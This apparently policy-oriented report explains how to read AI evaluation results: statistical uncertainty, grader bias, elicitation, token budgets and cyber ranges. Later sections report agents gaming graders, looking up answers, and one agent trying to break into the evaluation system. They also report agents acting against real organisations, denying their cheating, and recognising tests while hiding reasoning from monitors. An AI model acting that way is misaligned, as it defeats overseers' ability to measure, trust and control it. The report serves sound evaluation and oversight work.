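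Miller's invented example shows how counting wins can mislead a buyer. One model leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test of 5,000 questions, and its rival leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on a multilingual mathematics test. Only the first model's lead can be distinguished from chance, because the 95 per cent intervals for the rival's two leads both include zero.

A league table increases the risk of a false alarm, because six models make 15 pairs. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 54 per cent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tested six open models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about their ranking held up only when the analysis both compared the models question by question and corrected for the number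 of comparisons.

### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

In February 2026 NIST published its own guidance on these statistics, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report begins by separating two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the potential questions similar to those.

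Benchmark accuracy covers only the items in the test, so the between-item term drops out of the variance formula. With 100 questions and four trials of each, the interval in the table above would shrink from ±6.9 points to ±4.0. Benchmark accuracy is the right measure for an agency that has a complete list of the forms its tool must process. Most users of evaluations want to know how a system would perform on questions that aren't in the test, so they need generalized accuracy and its wider interval.

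To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model. This is a regression that estimates how able each AI model is and how hard each question is, both at once. The technique is new to most AI evaluators but common elsewhere. In defence testing, for example, Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes how analysts use mixed models to allow for a weapon system's good and bad days, so that they can generalize beyond the few days of the trial. A simple version for right-or-wrong questions is

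log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d, where d ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here p is the probability that the AI model answers the question correctly, a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. Using the logarithm of the odds keeps p between 0 and 1 for any a and d. The regression is "mixed" because it treats ability as a fixed quantity to estimate and the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve with spread σ. A model with an ability of 1 would have a 73 per cent chance on a question of average difficulty (d = 0) and a 27 per cent chance on a hard one (d = 2). To get generalized accuracy, the analyst averages p over the whole bell curve, including difficulties that no test question has.

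Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods produced similar scores but very different intervals. The common method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, running more trials of each item narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An official could truthfully report that one model in such a pair scored higher on the test, but would have no good evidence that it would also score higher on similar questions.

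The analysis also found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Estimates of difficulty can also help evaluators find faulty items, such as those in SWE-bench Verified, without checking every one by hand.

A set of models scored about 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables, the models were more consistent when given the same question repeatedly, but their scores varied more from question to question. A buyer might be able to learn which tables cause errors and avoid using the tool on them. On the arguments, more of the errors appeared in some trials but not others, so asking each question several times and taking the majority answer might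 help.

The mixed model's narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, including one about how difficulty varies. NIST notes that analysts can check some of these against the data. A more basic problem is that every interval for generalized accuracy treats the items as a random sample of some wider class, but only 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling. If the test's creators used whatever questions were easy to collect, the interval describes other questions that are easy to collect, which may be quite different from the agency's own work.

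### Variation from prompts and graders

The intervals described so far assume one prompt and one grader. Messing extends the variance formula to include both. Leaving out the terms for chance and for combinations of factors, it becomes

variance ≈ item variance / n + prompt variance / V + grader variance / M

for V versions of the prompt and M graders. Adding items does nothing to the last two terms. A tester with one prompt and one grader can therefore use thousands of items and get a very narrow interval around the wrong value. In Messing's simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, ordinary 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 78 per cent of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons. They had worked reasonably well with 100.

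How much each factor matters depends on the test. Messing had three AI models grade 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and found that the choice of grader accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average score. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no AI grader, differences between questions accounted for about 80 per cent and prompts for 2.7 per cent. But Messing had excluded one MMLU prompt because it lacked an instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70 per cent.

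These percentages come from small experiments and won't carry over to other tests. Messing recommends that evaluators run a small pilot with several prompts and graders to find where the variation in their own test comes from. For the safety benchmark, he projected that using three prompts and three graders would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost.

### Checking a model that grades other models

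Evaluators use AI graders because people are slow and expensive. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1 per cent of benchmarks used a model for at least some of the scoring. Averaging over several graders reduces the effect of their individual quirks, but it doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. According to the AI Security Institute, some studies suggest that AI graders favour answers from their own family of models, longer answers, and answers in a particular style or with certain keywords. A grader could therefore bias a comparison between an American and a Chinese model if it belongs to the same family as one of them.

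An evaluator who checks a sample of the grades against human judgement should report missed failures and false alarms separately, because overall agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. About 94 per cent of the answers in AILuminate are safe. A grader that called every answer safe would agree with a perfect human judge about 94 per cent of the time while missing every unsafe answer.

The human grades can also correct the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions a technique for this, prediction-powered inference. Suppose an AI grader marks 80 per cent of 5,000 answers correct, and people regrade 200 of them. If the people's average on those 200 answers is three percentage points lower than the AI grader's, the corrected score is 77 per cent. The interval has to include the uncertainty in the correction, which is based on only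 200 answers. UK AISI researchers have proposed using Bayesian versions of the regression described above to estimate the models' performance and the graders' biases together.

People also disagree with each other, so an AI grader can't match all of them. On 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons, Messing found that a single AI grader using a rating scale chose the same winner as the human voter 67.0 per cent of the time. Averaging over three graders and five prompts raised this to 72.5 per cent. That may be good enough to rank chatbots by popularity, but a safety decision would need a clearer standard than one person's preference.

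### Small tests and clean records

Tests that matter for national security are often small. Suppose that one model completes an attack on a cyber range in 3 of 10 runs and a newer model does so in 6 of 10. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors is unreliable at this size. It can extend below 0 or above 100 per cent, and when a model succeeds every time or never, its width shrinks to zero, as though the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of different sizes and found that these intervals covered the true value too rarely even with 100 items. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for a success rate p̂ in n runs is

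[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the older model this gives 11 to 60 per cent, and for the newer one 31 to 83 per cent.

An official can conclude that both models can complete this attack, since each has done it, and that the newer one probably succeeds in at least three runs in ten. But the results don't show whether the newer model is better or the two are equally good. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 runs, a gap of three or more would have appeared about 37 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 30 and 60 per cent, the tester would need about 40 runs of each model. Laboratory trials with a few dozen participants have the same sample-size problem.

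Running the model 40 times, or any number of times, on this range cannot show how it would do on a different network. With only one range, n = 1 in the variance formula.

A system that passes every run of a test may still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean runs the bound is about 3 per cent, and after 1,000 it is about 3 in 1,000. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, or about 4,750 runs if one fails. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day would still fail about ten times a day.

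The bound holds only if the 3,000 runs are independent and similar to real use. If a tester repeats 30 prompts 100 times each and the system handles some kinds of prompt reliably and others badly, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 3,000, and the bound is closer to 10 per cent.

Grader errors can also distort the calculation. A grader that wrongly flags 1 good answer in 100 will raise about 30 false alarms in 3,000 good runs, and somebody has to check them. A grader that misses real failures is more dangerous, because the record looks clean and nobody investigates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites recent work by Feng and colleagues on calibrating an imperfect AI grader so that a tester can use it to certify a low failure rate.

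### Planning the test in advance

An evaluator can work out before spending any money whether a test is large enough to answer the question. This is power analysis, and the Network recommends it for choosing the number of items. For a paired comparison of two models, Miller gives

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, ω² is the variance between items in the difference between the two models, and σ²_A and σ²_B are their within-item variances. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. With plausible values for the variances and no chance in the answers, detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many.

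When the number of questions is fixed, the same formula gives the smallest difference the test can reliably detect. In Miller's example, with 198 questions and some randomness in the answers, that difference is 13.2 points with one trial per question and 7.5 points with ten. Even unlimited trials would only reduce it to about 6.6 points, so the test is unsuitable for an agency that cares about a difference of two points.

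The calculation also assumes that the evaluator doesn't choose among several results after seeing them. If a tester tries ten equally good set-ups, with chance variation of three points between them, and reports the highest score, that score will be 4.6 points too high on average. Messing cites a case on Chatbot Arena, where 27 private variants of Llama 4 competed before its launch and only the best score appeared. A government tester could make the same error without meaning to mislead, for example by changing the grading rules after an awkward result or adding runs until a model crosses a threshold.

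Preregistration guards against this. The Network calls it best practice and describes it as writing, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before the evaluator gets access to the model. A useful plan would specify the items, prompts, number of trials, grading method and analysis, as well as which result would change the decision. An agency that doesn't want developers to see its test could file the plan privately with another official body. Evaluators can still investigate surprises, as long as they label the extra analysis as unplanned.

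### How often published evaluations state their uncertainty

Few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Messing notes that SWE-bench, the original version of the software benchmark discussed above, gave no interval. Even a published interval may leave out most of the uncertainty. Other benchmarks, including MLE-bench and PaperBench, which test whether agents can do machine learning work, reported only the variation between repeated runs on the same items. OpenAI resamples attempts in this way and acknowledges in its documentation that it "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

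A ranking can depend on which sources of variation the intervals include. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 tasks that they carry out by typing commands, and its leaderboard's intervals reflect only variation between repeated runs. Messing compared each of 17 models with the next one down. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs, but he found no clear difference in any pair when he included variation from the tasks and the scaffold.

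If a score is published without an interval, readers usually can't calculate one themselves because they lack the details. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5 per cent of the entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Only one party reported a result for 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in about half of the cases.

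## Was the model tested at its full ability?

A score can have a narrow interval and still be far too low. If a tester gives a cyber agent the wrong tools and stops it after ten minutes, repeating the test a thousand times will make the score more precise, but it won't show what the agent could do for a real attacker, who would choose better tools and let it run overnight. Elicitation means giving a model the prompts, tools and resources it needs for a test to show what it can do. The AI Security Institute points to research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have.

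How hard testers should try to bring out a model's full ability depends on the decision. A security tester has to match the effort of a skilled attacker, but if an agency's testers spend a month perfecting the prompts for an assistant, they will overestimate what untrained staff will get from it.

### Prompts, tools, attempts and safeguards

UK AISI's elicitation protocol is a checklist of good practice for experiments. The evaluator runs the model on a few items, reads what it did, changes the set-up and runs the model again. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, so others can judge whether the final set-up was fair.

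The prompt is usually the easiest thing to improve. An ambiguous instruction or an unfamiliar answer format can make a capable model fail, and the evaluator can rewrite the prompt by hand or have a language model suggest new versions. An agent also needs suitable tools, such as a terminal or a program for taking software apart. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and others in which adding a missing tool raised performance by over 10 per cent.

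In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, advises testers to separate spurious failures from real ones. If a run fails because a tool crashed, the tester can repair the tool and repeat the run, even during the final test. If it fails because the agent planned poorly, the tester should try to improve the agent's planning on practice tasks, but poor plans in the final test count against the agent. Scoring errors can also cause spurious failures. Kirgis and colleagues report that one scoring bug in a set of software tasks led to a 16 per cent underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance.

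Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they write to work through a problem before answering. Higher effort generally improves results but costs more, and the improvement can be especially large in advanced mathematics. The company that runs the model can also affect the score, because some providers save money by serving a compressed version or limiting how much text the model can take in. The Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference.

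The number of attempts changes what the score means. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success in all k attempts = p^k

A model that succeeds on half its attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and a 3 per cent chance of succeeding on all five. The first figure matters for an attacker who can see whether an attempt worked, and the second for an agency that must handle five similar claims correctly. Faulty tasks especially distort the second figure, because one unfair failure makes the whole set count as a failure. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks of τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer service agents, had led to an underestimate of nearly 50 per cent in the rate of success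 on all five attempts.

The evaluator must report whether safeguards were on or off, since refusals can hide an ability. AISI tests some models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, conditions its *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive". Such tests need strong containment. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

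### Keeping practice items out of the score

An evaluator who keeps adjusting the set-up can end up fitting it to the test items. Suppose an agent fails a task because it overlooks a configuration file, and the evaluator adds "check all configuration files" to the prompt. The score rises, partly because the evaluator knew where the answer was. As with reporting the best of ten set-ups, the score is then higher than the agent would achieve on new items, and readers can't tell by how much.

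The Network describes tuning and scoring on the same items as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". Its guide recommends dividing the items into three sets that don't overlap, and refers readers to UK AISI's protocol for the details. The evaluator explores with a handful of items, typically two to five, and studies the model's answers closely. Another 70 to 80 per cent are for tuning prompts and settings. The evaluator uses the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score, and shouldn't look at them until the tuning is finished. For a test of 100 items, the split could be 4, 72 and 24.

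A final score based on only 24 items is imprecise. If the model gets half of them right with one attempt at each, the 95 per cent interval is about ±20 percentage points. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, since the number of items in each set matters more than the proportions. Testers with a very large benchmark can set aside far more for the final score. A tester with only one cyber range can't split it and would have to tune the agent on other networks.

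### How the budget changes the score

Testers usually measure an agent's budget in tokens, the pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that a model reads and writes. The agent stops when the budget runs out. Until late 2025, a larger budget seemed to make little difference in cyber tests, because many agents got stuck long before they had used it up.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment that overturned this assumption. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of their own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. No model can process that much text at once, so the agents used compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the record with a summary.

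Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds four points, for example, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 17. The experiment had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and AISI couldn't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

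At AISI's limit, a run cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, five runs of each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 for one model. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, then falls, and rises again once most of the extra money goes to runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a useful guide for a buyer, but a security test should go beyond it because a hostile state might be willing to pay much more for a successful attack.

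*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) extended AISI's work beyond cyber security. It reports results for six models on five other benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the level typical of published evaluations.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried | Average gain (points) |
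|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work on the command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Testers already use large budgets on the two software benchmarks, so there was less to gain. On HealthBench, the models stopped improving within a very small budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

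Some of the gains also depended on help that a real user may not have. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was correct and could try again if it was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, trying again added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. McFadyen and colleagues also gave a model credit for its best answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one. Crediting the best answer is reasonable for simulating an attacker, who can see whether a break-in has worked, but it would be too generous for an office assistant, since a clerk asking a question doesn't know which of several answers is right.

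### Why a score needs a budget

The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is advancing. Testers often express an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks at 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, based on tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

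A fixed limit affects the longest tasks most because they need the most tokens. One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete it. But Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported AISI's warning that without the 2.5-million-token limit, models would succeed so often on its tasks that it could no longer calculate time horizons reliably. The 14-hour figure is therefore stronger evidence that the budget matters than of the exact length of task the models can complete.

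A score without a budget is incomplete, and even a score with one gives only a single point on a curve. AISI offers the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. If a government had set its threshold at 20 per cent, the model would be on either side of it depending on the tester's spending limit. McFadyen and colleagues propose reporting the whole curve, and they measure how steeply it is still rising at the largest budget, B:

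g = [score at B − score at B/2] / log₁₀ 2

If a model scores 44 per cent with 25 million tokens and 47 per cent with 50 million, g is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the token budget would add another 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues regard a g below 1 as weak growth. When the score is still rising steeply with the budget, the reported score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

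A flat curve also needs interpretation, because it can have different causes. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, whereas Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. On other tests, a time limit or a poor scaffold may flatten the curve.

An official deciding on a purchase can read the curve at the price the agency would pay per task. An official warning about misuse can use the low end to estimate what an attacker with little money could do, and the high end to estimate what a state could do. On AISI's cyber ranges, increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59 per cent, and AISI notes that the operator needed no particular technical sophistication to get them.

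### Scores earned by cheating

Giving an agent better tools and more time also gives it more ways to get a high score without doing the task. NIST points out that an agent that can write and run its own code has a very flexible means of finding these shortcuts. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe what CAISI found when it searched its old test records. They count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what the task was meant to measure and how the tester built it.

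Some agents looked up answers they were supposed to work out, which CAISI calls solution contamination. Unlike training data contamination, it happens during the test. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string called a flag, GPT-5 searched the internet for walkthroughs and copied the flag from one. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up a newer version of the program it had to repair, which already contained the fix.

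Other agents satisfied the automatic grader without solving the problem, which CAISI calls grader gaming. When o4-mini was supposed to repair one program, it switched off the check that had been failing. In CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, agents must exploit a particular flaw to produce an effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. Several models overloaded the server instead of exploiting the flaw.

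Successful cheating was rare on most of these tests. CAISI found it in 0.3 per cent of runs on each of Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, but in 4.8 per cent on CVE-Bench, where several models had discovered the same loopholes. These are minimum figures, since CAISI may have missed some cases. Attempts were much more common. CAISI found that every model it examined had tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, though none of the guesses succeeded.

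UK AISI defines cheating more broadly, as any out-of-scope or forbidden action that an agent takes as a shortcut, whether or not it succeeds. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model it tested for cheating in cyber evaluations tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 per cent of runs. The two institutes' percentages aren't comparable, because AISI counts attempts and CAISI's published rates count successes. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that the details of training matter more.

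In one case, AISI set up a cyber task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The agent instead tried to get into the evaluation system, using code it had placed on an outside service. The attempt set off AISI's security alarm but did no damage. A faulty task can therefore create a security problem as well as a misleading score.

CAISI has since changed its tests, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Its coding tests now run without internet access, while its cyber tests let agents install software and visit a list of approved sites. Cutting off the internet completely would prevent many shortcuts, but it could also make the score too low, because real attackers read documentation online. CAISI also rewrote the CVE-Bench instructions, which had banned looking up any further information about a flaw, even though human researchers often study the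 program's source code. The old instructions also hadn't said that the agent must actually use the flaw. If agents often break a rule, CAISI suggests having a second model check each run and mark violations as failures.

### Reading the transcripts

The score alone won't show whether an agent ran out of money, refused the task or cheated. To find out, the evaluator has to read the transcript, or log, which records the agent's instructions, written reasoning, commands and their results. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) was written by a group that includes staff of UK AISI, CAISI and METR. It advises evaluators to settle the purpose, organise the logs, read a sample by hand, turn their impressions into a precise question, build a scanner to answer it, check the scanner against human judgement, and then analyse the results. A scanner can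 be a word search or a language model with a list of things to look for.

Their worked example concerns a disappointing score on Cybench. The agents had ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When the researchers read some of the failed runs, they found agents that declined important steps as "too dangerous" or gave up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few of these cases but missed others, because the models refused in many different ways. The team therefore built a scanner based on a language model, with separate categories for agents that refused outright, avoided the task without saying so, or hesitated and then made progress. The researchers concluded that refusals were probably affecting the results, which someone who saw only the score could have mistaken for a lack of ability.

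Reading a random sample can miss rare events, so Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing some runs deliberately. A success with suspiciously few steps may contain a shortcut, and if an agent fails easy tasks but solves harder ones, the test may be faulty. Evaluators also have to read runs that a scanner didn't flag to estimate how much it misses. CAISI's scanners became more reliable when they could compare runs with the intended solution. CAISI preferred to start with scanners that flagged too much, since people could dismiss the false alarms.

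Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss the forbidden action. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, and says that to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores.

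Such reviews are becoming harder. Pilditch and Voudouris (2026) report in *Transect* that one evaluation of AI research skills produced almost 13 million tokens of transcript. They warn that analysts who use language models to interpret such records have a lot of freedom in what they ask and how they classify the answers, so two analysts could reach different conclusions from the same runs. Their software helps evaluators check each interpretation against the original transcript. Writing down the questions and categories in advance would limit analysts' freedom, as preregistration does for scores.

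### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when a tester detects cheating, it isn't obvious how to score the attempt. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, known as its 50 per cent time horizon. The test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

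| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The differences are so large because cheating occurred on some of the long tasks from which METR learns most about a strong model. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving three honestly, failing two honestly and cheating on five. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if the tester drops those attempts, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. At 30 per cent, the model's 50 per cent horizon is shorter than these tasks. At 60 or 80 per cent, the horizon is longer, and the tester has to extrapolate if the test has no longer tasks.

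Each rule makes a different assumption about how the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it would have failed, which underestimates a model that took a shortcut on a task it could do. Counting cheating as success assumes that it would have succeeded. Leaving the attempts out assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is unlikely if it cheats mainly on hard tasks. If METR caught all the cheating, the result without cheating should lie between the lowest and highest estimates. If METR missed some, even 11.3 hours could be too high.

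METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research tasks, and that it wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. An official who saw only "11 hours" would not know that the measurement had largely failed. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might get different numbers from the same model.

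### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens external validity because the model may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, distinguishes two effects. A model might perform below its real level in a test of dangerous abilities, or it might appear more honest or cooperative in a test of its tendencies than it would be after release. Better prompts and larger budgets won't necessarily correct either error.

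Reports of evaluation awareness became common in 2025 and 2026. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that the model said more often that it was being tested as training went on. The forum overview *Where we are on evaluation awareness* says OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent testing group, found something similar in o3 and o4-mini. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. These reports concern different models and tests, so they don't give a general rate of evaluation awareness.

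They also mainly cover what models write down. The Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is still an open research problem. Training can make the problem worse. According to the forum overview, Anthropic accidentally penalised certain kinds of written reasoning when training Mythos and Opus 4.7, which may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. A fall in reported awareness could therefore mean that the models recognise fewer tests, or only that they mention it less.

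It is less clear how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In experiments described in the talk, researchers suppressed a model's internal feature associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test much less often and misbehaved more. This would be expected if awareness had been improving its behaviour, but the speaker says questions about cause and effect remain.

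A larger test doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for situations like those tested, so the bound would then cover only situations that the model takes for tests. Testers can at least remove obvious clues. In AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour by agents, error messages displayed a folder name containing the word "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later. The Network asks evaluators to report any awareness of being tested that a model expresses and to discuss how it might have affected the results.

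METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But it warns that if later models misbehave much less in tests, they may have either improved or learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional test before release can't tell which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

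## What does a cyber test say about attacks on real networks?

Cyber security is one of the better fields for checking whether a test result holds outside the test. Evaluators can build increasingly realistic practice networks, and companies and governments report at least some of the attacks they suffer. But practice networks often have none of the staff, alarms and forgotten old machines that a hospital's network has.

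### From exam questions to real software

AISI started testing models' cyber capabilities in 2023 by asking them questions in a chat, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Such questions take little effort to ask, and they show whether a model knows what a certain type of software flaw is, but not whether it can find one.

AISI then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles like those in Cybench. The model has to act to find a hidden string, and a program can check whether it has succeeded. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the UK's science ministry, put success on apprentice-level cyber tasks at under 9 per cent in 2023 and around 50 per cent in 2025. A model first completed an expert-level task in 2025, and by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was succeeding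 at AISI's expert-level tasks 73 per cent of the time. But each puzzle tests only a few skills in isolation, and its author has planted a weakness. An agent can keep searching because it knows there is a way in, which an attacker on a real system can't assume.

In a cyber range, the agent has to combine skills across many machines. It might explore the network, break into one computer, find a password there and use it to get into the next. It has to keep track of its findings for hours, and one obstacle can block every later step.

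Tests on real software don't rely on planted flaws. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI found that the model could take control of a computer through a web browser and could combine several flaws in a well-protected operating system. The flaws in such a test are more realistic than the artificial ones usually found in a cyber range, but the test leaves out the surrounding organisation, which a range imitates.

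A single cyber score can also hide a weakness. Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, scores several skills separately. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100 per cent on individual challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws. But it scored only 52 per cent on evasion (avoiding detection), which a range without defenders does not test. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 per cent on evasion.

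### The Last Ones

AISI built The Last Ones, a range that simulates a company network, to measure long attacks. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps helps because, if only finished attempts counted, a model that always stopped at step 30 would score zero, the same as one that always stopped at step 3.

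AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference. But AISI points out that its estimates can change noticeably with a later version of the same model, so a government needs to know which version produced a result.

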